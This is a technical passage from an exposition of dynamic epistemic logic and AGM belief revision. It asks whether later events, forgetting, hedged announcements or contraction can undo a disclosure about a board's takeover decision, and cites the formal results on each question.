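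The trouble cannot arise if agents never rule out what is actually the case. Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Ruan (2011), in *Connecting dynamic epistemic and temporal epistemic logics*, ensure this by using only equivalence relations, both between worlds and between events. Each world or event then has a link to itself, links run in both directions, and wherever one link follows another, a direct link joins the start of the first to the end of the second. The new actual world has a link to itself for every agent because the old actual world and the actual event both did. The public message and the one that Carla watches Ben read fit this pattern, but the secret message does not, because Carla has no link from *yes* to *yes*.

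The theorem that nobody loses a belief holds for an agent like Alice only because she has come to believe everything, including what she believed before. Herzig objects that real agents revise their beliefs to try to keep them consistent, and that a logic which lets beliefs become contradictory neglects this. In 2018, Herzig also considered the problem of combining belief revision with multi-agent logic basically unsolved. The usual repair is to replace Alice's links with a plausibility order, so that she considers an open door unlikely but possible. Belardinelli and Zhang instead add an operation that gives agents new links. Either change removes the feature of product update that the preservation proof depends on, so Alice can give up beliefs that she could never lose in the standard model.

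## Which changes can later events reverse?

Once Ben knows *p*, purely epistemic events cannot take that knowledge away. The proof does not cover what Carla knows about Ben's ignorance, so an event may change that knowledge and a later one may restore the original state exactly. The proof also assumes that plain facts stay the same. Events that change them can also make people ignorant again.

### Clearing up a suspicion

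In the two-world model, the board accepted in *w*, the actual world, and refused in *v*, and only the assistant can tell the two apart. Ben glances at his phone in front of Carla. He is reading an advertisement, but Carla thinks the assistant may have told him what the board decided. The event model has three events: *yes* with the precondition *p*, *no* with the precondition "not *p*", and *nothing*, which can happen in either world. The actual event is *nothing*. Ben and the assistant can tell all three events apart, but Carla cannot tell any of them apart.

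Four pairs survive the product update: (*w*, *yes*), (*v*, *no*), (*w*, *nothing*), which is the actual world, and (*v*, *nothing*). Their links are as follows:

- The assistant links each world only to itself.
- Ben links each of the two *nothing* worlds to both of them. He links (*w*, *yes*) and (*v*, *no*) only to themselves.
- Carla links every world to all four.

Nobody has learned anything about the board. Carla used to know that Ben did not know whether *p*, and now she doesn't. No two of the four worlds are bisimilar, so this is a new state. The number of links has risen from 10 to 26.

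Ben now tells everyone, "I don't know whether the board accepted." This sentence is true in the two *nothing* worlds and false in the other two, so announcing it deletes (*w*, *yes*) and (*v*, *no*). Of the two remaining worlds, one has the facts of *w* and the other has those of *v*. The assistant can tell them apart, Ben and Carla cannot, and the model has 10 links. This is the original model except for the names of the worlds, so it meets the standard of full restoration.

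The reassurance has to be public to restore the original state. If the assistant secretly told Carla that Ben knew nothing, Ben would still believe that she suspected him.

If the assistant had told Ben, the four worlds and their links would be the same, but the actual world would be (*w*, *yes*). The sentence "Ben doesn't know whether the board accepted" would be false there, so nobody could truthfully announce it. A lie might reassure Carla, but Ben would still know *p*.

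### A test for exact restoration

In finite models, purely epistemic events can turn a state into any of its refinements and into nothing else. So if a disclosure turns M into N, later events of this kind can restore M exactly when M is a refinement of N, and a single event is then enough.

Bozzelli and colleagues also connect refinements with positive sentences. In finite models, one state is a refinement of another if and only if every positive sentence that is true in the other is true in it too. (They prove this for one agent's links at a time, and the same argument works for all agents together.) This gives a test:

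Purely epistemic events can turn N back into M if and only if every positive sentence true in N was already true in M.

Carla's suspicion passes the test, because it only destroyed knowledge of Ben's ignorance. Bozzelli and colleagues say that two states that refine each other have only "resolvable differences in uncertainty". Telling Ben about the board fails the test, because it makes "Ben knows that *p*" true. Letting Carla find out that he knows the answer also fails, although it tells her nothing about the board.

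### Changing the code

The product update has so far copied every plain fact from the old world to the new one. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi, in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, use events that also have postconditions. For each event *e* and each fact *q*, the postcondition is a sentence that fixes the new value of *q*:

*q* is true at (*x*, *e*) if and only if post(*e*)(*q*) was true at *x*.

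For instance, if *q* is "the coin shows heads", turning the coin over has the postcondition "not *q*". The rest of the product update stays the same.

Suppose the assistant sets a four-digit code for the office door. Ben and Carla do not know the code, so the model has 10,000 worlds, one for each possible code. Ben's and Carla's accessibility relations link every world to all 10,000, while the assistant's links each world only to itself. Then someone announces to everyone that the code is 7314, which leaves only the world with that code.

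The assistant now draws a new code at random. Ben and Carla know about the change but do not see the result. The event model has 10,000 events, one for each number. No event has a precondition, and each event's postconditions make its number the only code. Only the assistant can tell the events apart.

Pairing one world with 10,000 events gives 10,000 worlds, each with a different code. Ben's and Carla's links again connect all of these worlds to one another, and the assistant's links again connect each world only to itself. The model has the same worlds and links as before the disclosure, but a different world is probably the actual one, since the new code is unlikely to be 7314. Ben and Carla know as little about the current code as they did at the start.

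This model treats "the code is 0000", "the code is 0001" and so on as 10,000 separate facts. In *On the Role of Postconditions in Dynamic First-Order Epistemic Logic*, Neyrand and Pinchinat (2022) use events that update predicates, so a modeller can write "*x* is the code" once to cover every number.

People can lose their knowledge of a fact even if the fact does not change. In an example by van Ditmarsch and Kooi, a coin lies heads up under a cup, and neither Anne nor Bill knows which side is showing. In one event, Anne looks at the coin while Bill watches her. In another, Bill either turns the coin over without seeing it or does nothing, and Anne cannot tell which. If the second event follows the first, the result has four worlds, and at each of them both Anne and Bill consider heads and tails possible, so the four worlds merge into the original two. If Bill did nothing, heads is still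 up and the original state is restored exactly, although Anne has seen the coin.

In the same way, the company could make it so that Ben and Carla no longer know the code by leaving them unsure whether it had changed. This would be poor protection, because anyone who tried 7314 could still open the door.

### What the recipients still know

The code model returns to its old form partly because it contains no facts about the past. Suppose we add the facts "Monday's code was 0000", "Monday's code was 0001" and so on, where Monday is the day of the disclosure. (Van Ditmarsch and Kooi use the same device in one of their proofs, storing values in new facts before an event overwrites the old ones.)

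Before the disclosure, Monday's code and the current code are the same number in each of the 10,000 worlds. After the redraw, the current code still varies from world to world, but Monday's code is 7314 in all of them. Ben therefore knows that Monday's code was 7314, which he did not know at the start. Neither the redraw nor any later event can change what Monday's code was, so by the proof in the previous section, Ben will always know it.

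Van Ditmarsch's survey defines a restricted form of bisimilarity, which compares models only on a chosen set of facts. The models before the disclosure and after the redraw are bisimilar if that set contains only facts about the current code, but not if it includes facts about Monday's code. The difference matters if the old code also opens another door, or if the leaked secret was an encryption key and Ben has kept messages encrypted with it.

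Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that with postconditions, some event leads from almost any finite state to any other. The two exceptions are that an event cannot give consistent beliefs to an agent who has no links and so believes everything, and that it can change only finitely many facts. When every agent considers the actual world possible, the construction takes two steps. First, everybody learns a sentence that singles out the actual world, which leaves one world. Then they apply an event model copied from the desired state. It has one event for each world in that state, and each event's postconditions set the facts to match that world.

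In the takeover example, this theorem supplies an event that makes Ben and Carla ignorant of *p* again. But the event works only if they cannot rule out that something has just made it false that the board accepted the offer yesterday, and nothing could change that past fact. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi remark that the power to change facts arbitrarily "gives too much freedom", and that a modeller can limit it by allowing only certain events, such as the legal moves of a game.

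The preservation proof still works for *p* as long as no allowed event changes *p*, even if those events change other facts. It also works for every positive sentence built only from facts that no allowed event changes.

### Repeating the same event

An old state might also return without anyone trying to restore it, if the same kind of event keeps happening. Johan van Benthem conjectured that repeating a purely epistemic event on a finite state would produce only finitely many different states. Sadzik refuted this in *Exploring the Iterated Update Universe* (2006). One counterexample is structured like an exchange in which either a message or its acknowledgement can get lost, and repeating it can produce new states forever.

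If the preconditions mention only plain facts, such as "the board accepted", and the event changes no facts, Sadzik shows that repeating the event eventually settles every sentence on one truth value. With *r* possible events, a sentence with *n* nested layers of "knows" settles after at most *r*<sup>*n*+1</sup> repetitions. Klein and Rendsvig (2017), in *Convergence, Continuity and Recurrence in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, conclude that the states converge to a single limit, which the event leaves unchanged. The sequence may never reach this limit, but it cannot cycle.

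Sadzik's lemmas also yield a stronger result, which covers different messages as well as repeated ones. In a finite model, no series of messages whose preconditions concern only plain facts can reverse a change that one of them made. The order of such messages makes no difference. Suppose that one of them, E, turns a finite state M into N, and that later ones, taken together as F, turn N back into M. Then E and F, each occurring *n* times in any order, also lead from M to M, and one more E leads to N. But for any given sentence, one more E makes no difference to its truth once *n* is large enough. So the same sentences are true in M and N, and E changed nothing. This is why someone had to say something about what Ben knew to clear up Carla's suspicion.

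If an event's preconditions may mention knowledge, repeating the event can undo its effect. In an example of Sadzik's, Carla knows whether some fact *q* is true and Ben does not. There are two possible events. The first can occur wherever Ben considers it possible that *q* is false. The second can occur only where *q* is true and Carla knows that Ben considers it possible that *q* is false. Ben can tell the events apart but Carla can't, and the one that actually occurs is always the first.

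After one round there are three worlds, and if *q* is true, Carla is no longer sure that Ben doesn't know it. This uncertainty makes the second event impossible in the next round. The first event is impossible in the world where Ben has found out, so that world disappears and the original two remain. Carla's suspicion is therefore present only after odd-numbered rounds.

Sadzik did not know whether longer cycles existed. Klein and Rendsvig prove that cycles of every length exist. These cycles arise either when the preconditions mention knowledge and the facts stay fixed, or when the preconditions mention only facts and the events change some of those facts.

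Under the same two conditions, some sequences never repeat a state but repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each earlier one. Two states are close if they agree on all sentences up to a high number of nested layers of "knows". Klein and Rendsvig obtain such a sequence by making updates imitate a computer that counts up in binary. Each digit has its own world, with the lowest digit nearest the actual world. A sentence with few nested layers can describe only the digits near the actual world, and the lowest *n* digits return every 2<sup>*n*</sup> counts, even though the whole number never does.

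As long as events do not change the facts, no positive knowledge is lost in any of these returns, so Ben either knows *p* throughout a cycle or never knows it.

### Fixed and replaceable facts

Passwords, door codes and encryption keys are replaceable. Changing a door code can make it false that the code is 7314, and anyone who had learned that code would know only what it used to be.

Past events are fixed, but a diagnosed condition may or may not last. If Carla has pneumonia, she may recover, though it will remain true that a doctor diagnosed it in May. If she has an inherited disorder, she may have it for life. Whether a recipe for a poison works depends on chemistry, which nobody can change. The authorities can restrict the ingredients, which may stop Ben from making the poison, but he will still know how to make it.

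A fact that later events can change becomes fixed once we add a date to it. Replacing a code, for example, doesn't change what the code was on Monday. Whether replacing a leaked password is enough therefore depends on whether the harm comes from knowing the password that works now or the one that worked when it leaked.

When agents have perfect recall, a truthful message can clear up an unfounded doubt about what someone else knows, and whoever controls a changeable fact can make knowledge of it out of date by changing the fact. Once such a recipient has learned a fact that no event can change, they will continue to know it.

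## Do logics of the past and of forgetting supply an undo?

The proof that no purely epistemic event can make Ben stop knowing that the board accepted covers only the standard theory. Logicians have since added operators that evaluate a sentence as of an earlier moment, and others that make an agent less informed. Several of these lead from the state after a disclosure to the state before it, or to something like it. But the company could not use them to take back what it told Ben, because each one describes the past, relies on a stored record, or changes Ben's mental state.

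### Yesterday

Ordinary dynamic epistemic logic has operators for what is true after an event but none for what was true before it. In *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions*, Renne, Sack and Yap (2014) add a "yesterday" operator for what was true one step ago. Their models contain a second kind of link, from a world to the same world one step earlier. Their event models contain an extra event, here called *copy*, which can happen in any world and which every agent can tell from the other events. In the product update, *copy* reproduces the whole old model inside the new one.

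In the two-world model, where the board accepted in *w* and refused in *v*, the public announcement of *p* now has two events, *yes* and *copy*. Three pairs survive: (*w*, *copy*), (*v*, *copy*) and (*w*, *yes*), which is the actual world. Agents keep the links between (*w*, *copy*) and (*v*, *copy*) that they had between *w* and *v*, and a yesterday link leads from (*w*, *yes*) back to (*w*, *copy*). The sentence "Ben knows that the board accepted, but yesterday he didn't" is therefore true.

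This model contains a refused world, but Ben still knows *p* because he has no link to that world from the actual one. The preservation proof still applies, so no later event will give him such a link. An event also cannot make (*w*, *copy*) the actual world again, because the new actual world is always a pair that begins with the current one.

In a simpler system that Renne and colleagues also describe, where every event takes exactly one step, "yesterday" obeys the law

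[*e*] yesterday φ ↔ (pre(*e*) → φ).

If the event *e* can happen, then "yesterday φ" is true after it exactly when φ is true before it. Stepping back after an event restores the truth value of every sentence, as an inverse would, but the step back happens only while someone works out whether a sentence is true. The language also allows another event after the step back, as in "yesterday, an announcement of the price alone would have left Ben ignorant of the board's decision". That sentence describes what a different message would have done, and Ben knows *p* the whole time.

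Keeping a record makes states harder to restore. Renne and colleagues measure the time at a world by how many yesterday links lead back from it, and they show that a sentence can express "the time is *n*". Every event that takes time raises this number, and no event lowers it as long as events leave the record intact, so a later state never counts as the same as an earlier one. In the earlier example, Ben cleared up Carla's suspicion and the original state returned exactly. With a record it does not return, because Carla ends up knowing that yesterday she was unsure about Ben, which she did not know at the start.

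### Before an announcement

A "yesterday" link points to the right state because the model has stored it. Balbiani and colleagues study an operator for "before the announcement of φ" that has no such link. They wanted it to range over all the larger models that the announcement turns into the current one, but they could not find axioms for that logic. Instead, they fix in advance a set of worlds and a collection of its subsets. Each subset contains the worlds that a single agent might consider possible at some moment. An announcement of φ leads from a subset to the part of it where φ is true. Going back leads to every subset in the collection that the announcement would have reduced to the present one.

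Suppose Ben is the agent and the stock contains every non-empty subset of the four worlds for the decision and the price. After the announcement of *p*, going back leads to every starting point that the auditor in the earlier example could not rule out for Ben. One of the axioms guarantees that his real starting point is among them, but nothing distinguishes it from the others.

Balbiani and colleagues also prove that their operator cannot be defined from the others, and the proof shows why the record is necessary. The takeover example can be modelled in two ways, with Ben considering only *w* possible in both. In the first model, the stock contains the subset with both *w* and *v*, and in the second it contains only the two single-world subsets. Every sentence about what Ben knows now, or would know after further announcements, has the same truth value in both models. But only in the first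 could he have considered a refusal possible before the announcement of *p*.

Other systems keep the record elsewhere. Aucher and Herzig (2011), in *Exploring the power of converse events*, use transitions between possible worlds, so a converse event simply follows a transition backwards. Baltag, Özgün and Vargas Sandoval, in *Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Memory*, add to each model a memory of the initial states, before any communication took place. The memory also helps with axiomatization: the paper gives a complete set of axioms for its logic, while it was still an open question whether a comparable set exists for the original version without memory.

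### States in which agents know less

A refinement may drop links, but each of its links must have a counterpart in the old model. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues study the converse relation, simulation, in which every old link must have a counterpart and new links may appear. A purely epistemic event, whether an announcement or a secret message, produces a refinement of the state before it, so the earlier state is a simulation of the later one. The models covered by an operator for "in some simulation" therefore include the state before any disclosure. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that one can read this as forgetting, but they prefer to think of an earlier state in which the agents knew less.

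Such an operator reaches too many states. According to the same paper, there are "far more ways to become less informed" than to become more informed. Once *p* is common knowledge, the simulations include the state before the announcement, but also states in which only Carla is ignorant of *p*, and states in which Ben knows *p* and Carla is unsure whether he does. The statement "In some simulation, Ben does not know that *p*" is true, but it doesn't specify which of these states to go back to.

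Their other operator, "originally", does select a single state, the model with one world for each combination of plain facts, where no agent can tell any world from any other. If *p* is the only fact, this model has the two worlds *w* and *v*, and even the assistant cannot tell them apart. The sentence "originally, the assistant did not know whether the board accepted" is therefore true, although in the story the assistant had the minutes before it told anyone. Restoring the state before the disclosure would mean removing what Ben and Carla learned and keeping what the assistant knew, but "originally" goes back to a state where nobody knew any facts.

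Logicians have also defined reverse announcements, which add links from the current worlds to hypothetical worlds. Product update cannot represent these operations, because every link it gives an agent derives from an old one. A reverse announcement produces a very general version of what may have come before the original announcement, and announcing the same sentence again does not always lead back to the current state.

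### Forgetting a fact

Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues (2018), in *Forgetting complex propositions*, model a single agent who forgets whether something is true. For a plain fact such as *p*, they keep the current model and add two copies of it, one where *p* is false in every world and one where *p* is true in every world. Two worlds in the new model are linked for the agent, whichever copies they belong to, if the worlds they came from were linked.

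Forgetting sometimes restores Ben's state exactly. Suppose he started with all four worlds and the announcement of *p* left him with the two accepted ones. Forgetting whether *p* adds a refused world at each price. The copy where *p* is true duplicates the accepted worlds and merges with them, so Ben is back to four. If he had known from the start that the price was high, the announcement would have left him with one world. Forgetting would then add only the refused world at that price, so he would still know the price, as he did before the announcement.

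Forgetting does not restore Ben's earlier state if he knew of some connection between the two facts. Suppose he knew that the board would have refused only a low price, so that he started with three worlds. The announcement leaves the same two accepted worlds as before, and forgetting again produces four. Ben now considers it possible that the board refused a high price, which he had ruled out before the announcement. Any operation that uses only the state after the announcement must fail in some such case.

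A further problem is that there may be several ways to forget a compound statement. Suppose Ben has been told "the board accepted, and the price was high", and forgets whether this is true. He need only become unsure about the decision or about the price. Fernández-Duque and colleagues allow both results, and count a sentence as true after the forgetting only if it is true in both. In one result, Ben has forgotten whether the price was high but still knows that the board accepted. Neither result contains all four worlds he considered possible before he was told.

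Formally, forgetting a fact is an event with postconditions, like the redrawing of the door code. The event that actually happens changes no facts, but Ben cannot tell it from events that make *p* true or false. The door code really could change, but nobody can change what the board decided yesterday, so here the postconditions only represent a loss of memory. Ben's state changes because something happens to his memory, and no information has to reach him. To undo the disclosure, Carla's view of him would also have to change. If only Ben forgets, she still believes that he knows *p*, because she was there when he heard it.

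Logicians also use "forgetting" for a calculation in which nobody loses any knowledge. To forget *p* in a sentence, one makes two copies of the sentence, replaces *p* with "true" in one and "false" in the other, and joins them with "or". The result keeps everything the original sentence implies that does not depend on *p*. In *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge*, Su, Sattar and colleagues (2014) use this to work out what one agent knows about another. For example, suppose Alice has sent Bob a message and received an acknowledgement. She finds out what Bob knows by forgetting, in this sense, everything in her own knowledge that Bob cannot observe, and she still knows all of it afterwards.

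### Losing a skill

In *Epistemic Skills*, Liang and Wáng (2024) connect knowledge with ability by labelling each pair of worlds with a set of skills. An agent can tell the two worlds apart only if she has a skill outside that set, so she can learn facts by gaining skills and forget them by losing skills. In their example, an agent with three skills considers two worlds possible, and a fact is true in both. Without two of these skills, she can no longer rule out two other worlds where the fact is false, so she stops knowing it.

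A skill in this sense can also be a privilege, such as access to a file. Suppose that Ben knows what the board decided only because the company let him into the archive where it keeps the minutes. If the company revokes his access, the model returns to exactly what it was before. (This works because he had no access earlier. If someone gains two skills, one of which they already had, then taking both away leaves them with less than they started with.)

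This is a realistic undo for a recipient who has to look up the answer each time. It doesn't help if Ben has read the minutes and remembers them. In Liang and Wáng's models, an agent's knowledge depends only on the agent's current skills, so Ben's memory of the minutes would have to count as a separate skill, which the company cannot revoke.

### "The board might have refused"

The operator that comes closest to a retraction is one that a person could actually say. Belardinelli and Zhang call it a hedged public announcement, and its content is that some sentence φ might be false. It works differently on different agents:

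- An agent who believes φ gets new links to all the worlds in the model where φ is false.
- An agent who already considers it possible that φ is false keeps the same links as before.

Suppose first that the model contains only Ben and Carla and two worlds, *w* and *v*, which neither of them can tell apart. Someone announces *p*, and the announcement deletes links instead of worlds, so both now have links only to *w*. Then someone announces that the board might have refused. Ben and Carla believe that it accepted, so they each get back their links to *v* at both worlds, which restores the original model exactly.

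The result changes if the model includes the assistant. The assistant also believes that the board accepted, so the hedge gives it a link to *v* as well. It now doubts what it read in the minutes, which it did not doubt before the disclosure.

More facts cause trouble even without the assistant. Take the four worlds for the decision and the price, and suppose Ben already knew the price but Carla did not. The actual world is "accepted at a high price". From there, Ben and Carla have links to the following worlds:

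| | Before the announcement | After "the board accepted" | After "it might have refused" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | accepted-high, refused-high | accepted-high | accepted-high, refused-high, refused-low |
| Carla | all four | accepted-high, accepted-low | all four |

Carla is back where she started. Ben now considers an extra world possible, "refused at a low price", so he no longer knows the price, although nobody said anything to make him doubt it. He has also become unsure of his own beliefs. He believes that if the board accepted, the price was high. But in the extra world he does not believe this, and because he considers that world possible, he does not believe that he believes it.

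Hedging a different sentence would not fix this. The sentence has to be false in both refused worlds for Carla to get them both back. Ben must also believe the sentence, or he would not get back "refused at a high price", but then he gets the other refused world too. Belardinelli and Zhang prove a similar result for an example in which Alice comes to doubt that she closed her office door and wrongly loses her belief that there is a department meeting in the afternoon.

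They solve the problem with more general event models, which have extra links between events. In the product update, an agent gets a link from (*x*, *e*) to (*y*, *f*) if the usual condition holds or if there is an extra link from *e* to *f*, even if the agent had ruled out *y*. For Ben and Carla, we can use one event for each combination of decision and price, and connect them all with ordinary links. Ben's extra links lead from each event to the refusal at the same price, and Carla's lead from each event to both refusals. After the update, both have exactly the links they started with.

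### What it takes to restore the links

The same method works much more widely. Belardinelli and Zhang note that if each world in a model has a sentence that is true only there, one of their general updates can replace all the agents' links with any others while keeping the worlds and the facts the same. In the takeover example, the plain facts are enough to tell the worlds apart. So after an announcement that deleted only links, some event restores the original state exactly, even with the assistant in the model.

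This depends on the refused worlds still being in the model. A true announcement of *p* leads to the same epistemic state whether it deletes links or worlds, but a hedge can restore the original state only if the worlds remain. Otherwise it has no world to link to and does nothing. Nobody considers these worlds possible any longer, so they are a record kept by whoever built the model, not part of what Ben and Carla know or believe.

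The designer of the restoring event must also know the original links. For Ben, the company would have to know that he was already sure of the price, what Carla thought he knew, and what he thought about her. It cannot work this out from the state after the disclosure, so it must have recorded this information beforehand.

Even a perfect record would not make the event happen. An event model with extra links stipulates that Ben begins to consider a refusal possible, but in reality he would need a reason to. He may remember the original message or have seen the minutes, and the company's saying "the board might have refused" would not change that. The company also knows that the board accepted, so it would be trying to mislead him. If he believes it, he loses the fact through deception; otherwise he still believes *p*.

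## Does AGM contraction restore what was believed before a revision?

In standard dynamic epistemic logic, Ben can never stop believing *p*. AGM has an operation for giving up a belief, called contraction. Contraction by *p* removes *p* from Ben's beliefs, but it may not return him to the belief set he had before the message, which is the most that a theory of belief sets could restore.

### Postulates and identities

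Write K for a belief set, Cn(X) for everything that follows logically from X, and ¬*p* for "not *p*". Expansion has a simple definition:

K + *p* = Cn(K ∪ {*p*}).

Contraction, written K ÷ *p*, has no such formula. If several beliefs jointly imply *p*, at least one of them has to go, and Gärdenfors points out in *Belief Revision* (1992) that logic alone gives no reason to pick one over another. AGM therefore sets out postulates that any acceptable contraction must satisfy. Four of them matter here:

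- Success: K ÷ *p* does not contain *p*, unless *p* is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: K ÷ *p* contains only sentences that were already in K.
- Vacuity: if *p* is not in K, then K ÷ *p* = K.
- Recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ *p*) + *p*.

Two other basic postulates require that the result is a belief set and that giving up either of two logically equivalent sentences leaves the same beliefs. Two further postulates cover giving up sentences of the form "*p* and *q*".

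Revision, K ∗ *p*, has postulates of its own, but one can also define it from contraction. The Levi identity, after Isaac Levi, is

K ∗ *p* = (K ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

In words, Ben first gives up any belief that *p* is false and then adds *p*. The Harper identity, after William Harper, goes the other way:

K ÷ *p* = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬*p*).

To give up *p*, Ben keeps those of his beliefs that he would still hold after learning that *p* is false.

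Schulte, in *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?*, proves that, under mild assumptions about the logic, the Harper identity can produce a given contraction if and only if that contraction satisfies recovery. To see why contractions produced this way satisfy recovery, suppose Ben believes *p* and *r*. Then he believes "if *p* then *r*", and he would still believe it after learning ¬*p*, because the conditional counts as true whenever *p* is false. It therefore survives the contraction, and *r* follows once he adds *p* again.

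### Adding first and giving up second

Recovery concerns someone who gives up a belief and then regains it. In an example from *Criticism of the Model* (Fermé and Hansson, 2018), a man believes that he has his latchkey on him, fails to find it in his usual pocket, and half a second later finds it and has all his original beliefs back. Together with inclusion, recovery guarantees that (K ÷ *p*) + *p* = K whenever *p* is in K.

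Undoing a disclosure requires the opposite order. Ben starts without *p*, adds it, and then gives it up, so the equation would have to be

(K + *p*) ÷ *p* = K.

No AGM postulate guarantees that contraction restores what was believed before a revision. In the takeover example, suppose Ben at first believes only *q*, "the offered price was above 50 dollars a share", and its consequences. He considers two worlds possible, one where the offer was accepted at a high price and one where it was refused at a high price. He learns *p*, which leaves only the world where it was accepted. Then he gives up *p*.

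The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes contraction in terms of worlds. If Ben believes *p*, contraction by *p* keeps all the worlds he considers possible and adds one or more worlds where *p* is false. There are two such worlds here, so he has three options:

| Refused worlds that Ben readmits | Worlds he then considers possible | What he then believes |
|---|---|---|
| high price | accepted-high, refused-high | *q* |
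| low price | accepted-high, refused-low | *p* if and only if *q* |
| both | accepted-high, refused-high, refused-low | if *p* then *q* |

All three outcomes satisfy every AGM postulate, but only the first is his earlier belief set.

Partial meet contraction, the construction in the original AGM paper, finds every largest subset of the belief set that does not imply *p*, selects the best of these, and keeps what the selected ones have in common. After the message, Ben believes both *q* and "*p* if and only if *q*". Together these imply *p*, so he can't keep both. One of the largest subsets consists of the consequences of *q*, and the other of the consequences of "*p* if and only if *q*". The choice between them is ambiguous because a belief set does not record that Ben believed *q* all along and acquired the other belief only as a by-product of the message. Other constructions leave the same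 choice open. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) lists several, including one based on Grove's spheres, that the same eight postulates characterize exactly.

To undo the message, contraction by *p* must readmit exactly the worlds that the message removed. The message removed no worlds where *p* is true, and Recovery ensures that contraction readmits none. But Recovery does not ensure that the readmitted worlds where *p* is false are exactly the ones Ben considered possible before the message. If he already believed *p*, there were no such worlds, yet Success still requires contraction to readmit at least one. Ben then loses his belief in *p*, even though he held it before the message.

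### Messages that contradict a belief

So far the message has been compatible with what Ben believed. If he believed ¬*p* beforehand, contraction can never restore his belief set. He gives up ¬*p* when he accepts the message, and contracting by *p* does not bring it back, because under the inclusion postulate, contraction adds no beliefs. To regain ¬*p*, he would have to revise by it.

A second revision may not restore Ben's other beliefs. Suppose Ben believes ¬*p* and *q*, while Carla believes ¬*p* and ¬*q*, where *p* means that the board accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a drastic rule that still satisfies the AGM postulates. Under this rule, anyone who learns the opposite of something they believed keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. When Ben and Carla learn *p*, both end up believing only *p* and its consequences. A function that takes their present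 belief set as its input must give the same output for both, so it can't return Ben to *q* and Carla to ¬*q*.

The rule may be at fault, since news about the board's decision should not make anyone forget the price. Logicians have proposed extra postulates that protect beliefs irrelevant to the new information. Under such postulates, Ben would end up believing *p* and *q*, and Carla would end up believing *p* and ¬*q*.

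Different belief sets can become the same set after revision. Suppose a belief set K contains ¬*p*. By the Levi identity, revising K by *p* means first contracting it to K ÷ ¬*p*, then adding *p* to get K ∗ *p*. Someone who starts with K ÷ ¬*p* doesn't believe ¬*p* and has no other belief that conflicts with *p*, so on learning *p* they simply add it and also arrive at K ∗ *p*. So under every AGM revision, whenever a message overturns a belief, at least two earlier belief sets lead to the same later one, and no function of the later one can return both.

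### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most disputed of the AGM postulates, mainly because of counterexamples by Isaac Levi and Sven Ove Hansson. In Hansson's best-known case, a woman reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later she learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra had a child. It seems reasonable for her to believe this and nothing more specific, but recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter.

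The conditional from Schulte's result causes this. When the reader gives up "Cleopatra had a child", she readmits only worlds where Cleopatra was childless. In those worlds "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter" is trivially true, so the reader still believes it. Fermé and Hansson also give a numerical example. Someone who believes that a number is divisible by 6 gives up the belief that it is even, and then learns that it is divisible by 8. By recovery, this person must conclude that it is divisible by 24.

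The same would happen with a retracted disclosure. Suppose the assistant tells Ben that the board accepted a high price, and the company later persuades him that the message was a hoax, so he gives up *p*. If a newspaper then reports that the board accepted, without mentioning the price, under AGM Ben again believes that the price was high, because "if the board accepted, the price was high" remained in his belief set.

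David Makinson, one of the three originators of AGM, replied that such examples depend on the reasons for beliefs, which belief sets leave out. The reader believes in the son only because of the book. Makinson argued that counterexamples to recovery appear once contraction takes such reasons into account, but that recovery is acceptable for a "naked" theory, a set of sentences with no record of reasons. Hansson answered that people's actual beliefs always come with reasons, which guide our intuitions about any example, so intuitive examples cannot count for or against recovery in naked theories.

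Glaister (2000), in *Recovery Recovered*, defends recovery differently, by arguing that the examples misidentify what the person gives up. On learning that the book is a novel, the reader intends to drop more than "Cleopatra had a child". As Fermé and Hansson report the proposal, she gives up three sentences at once:

- Cleopatra had a son or a daughter.
- She had a son or no daughter.
- She had a daughter or no son.

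To give up all three beliefs, the reader must readmit worlds where Cleopatra had no children, only a daughter, and only a son. She then has no opinion about Cleopatra's children, just as before she opened the book. When she later learns that there was a child, she rules out only the childless world. In a review of *Recovery recovered*, Makinson suggests that the two defences may have something in common, because a person who speaks of discarding a belief may mean discarding everything that depends on it too.

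Glaister's answer does preserve the postulate, but undoing a disclosure then means identifying and giving up everything the message added, not just the one sentence that caused the trouble. In the Cleopatra case, this requires knowing what the reader thought beforehand.

Others reject recovery even for naked theories. *Counterexamples to recovery and the filtering condition* (2003) argues that a smaller belief set may have just as much informational value as a larger one, so a contraction that minimizes the loss of value need not keep every sentence it could. In *Recovery and epistemic residue* (1999), Hansson accepts recovery as a by-product of a deliberately simplified model but not as a requirement of rationality. He argues that we should expect rejected beliefs to leave some residue, but not always enough to bring back all the old beliefs.

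The answer depends largely on what contraction is supposed to represent. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) calls recovery "entirely natural" on its own interpretation, but grants that it may be open to question if contraction is an actual change of belief in response to some input. Undoing a disclosure would be an actual change, and where Ben got his beliefs would matter, so Hansson's objections are stronger here than they are against AGM as an abstract theory.

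Dropping recovery creates other problems. Severe withdrawal, the best-known alternative to AGM contraction on belief sets, makes unrelated beliefs depend on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, either giving up the first belief makes her lose the second, or giving up the second makes her lose the first.

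### Belief bases

Hansson's alternative applies contraction to a belief base, which lists the beliefs a person holds in their own right, without everything that follows from them. Derived beliefs disappear when nothing left in the base implies them. The reader's base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter". To give up "Cleopatra had a child", she has to delete both. If she later adds "Cleopatra had a child", the base contains only that belief.

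Recovery fails for bases, so they need another safeguard against deleting too much. The main one is relevance, according to *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere* (Rocha and Wassermann, 2026). Relevance requires that if contraction by *p* deletes a sentence *r*, some set between the contracted base and the original base does not imply *p* but would if *r* were added.

With belief bases, contraction restores Ben's original beliefs in the case where belief sets left three options. His base is initially {*q*}. The message changes it to {*q*, *p*}, and contraction by *p* returns it to {*q*}. The sentence "*p* if and only if *q*" was never in the base, so there is no need to choose between it and *q*.

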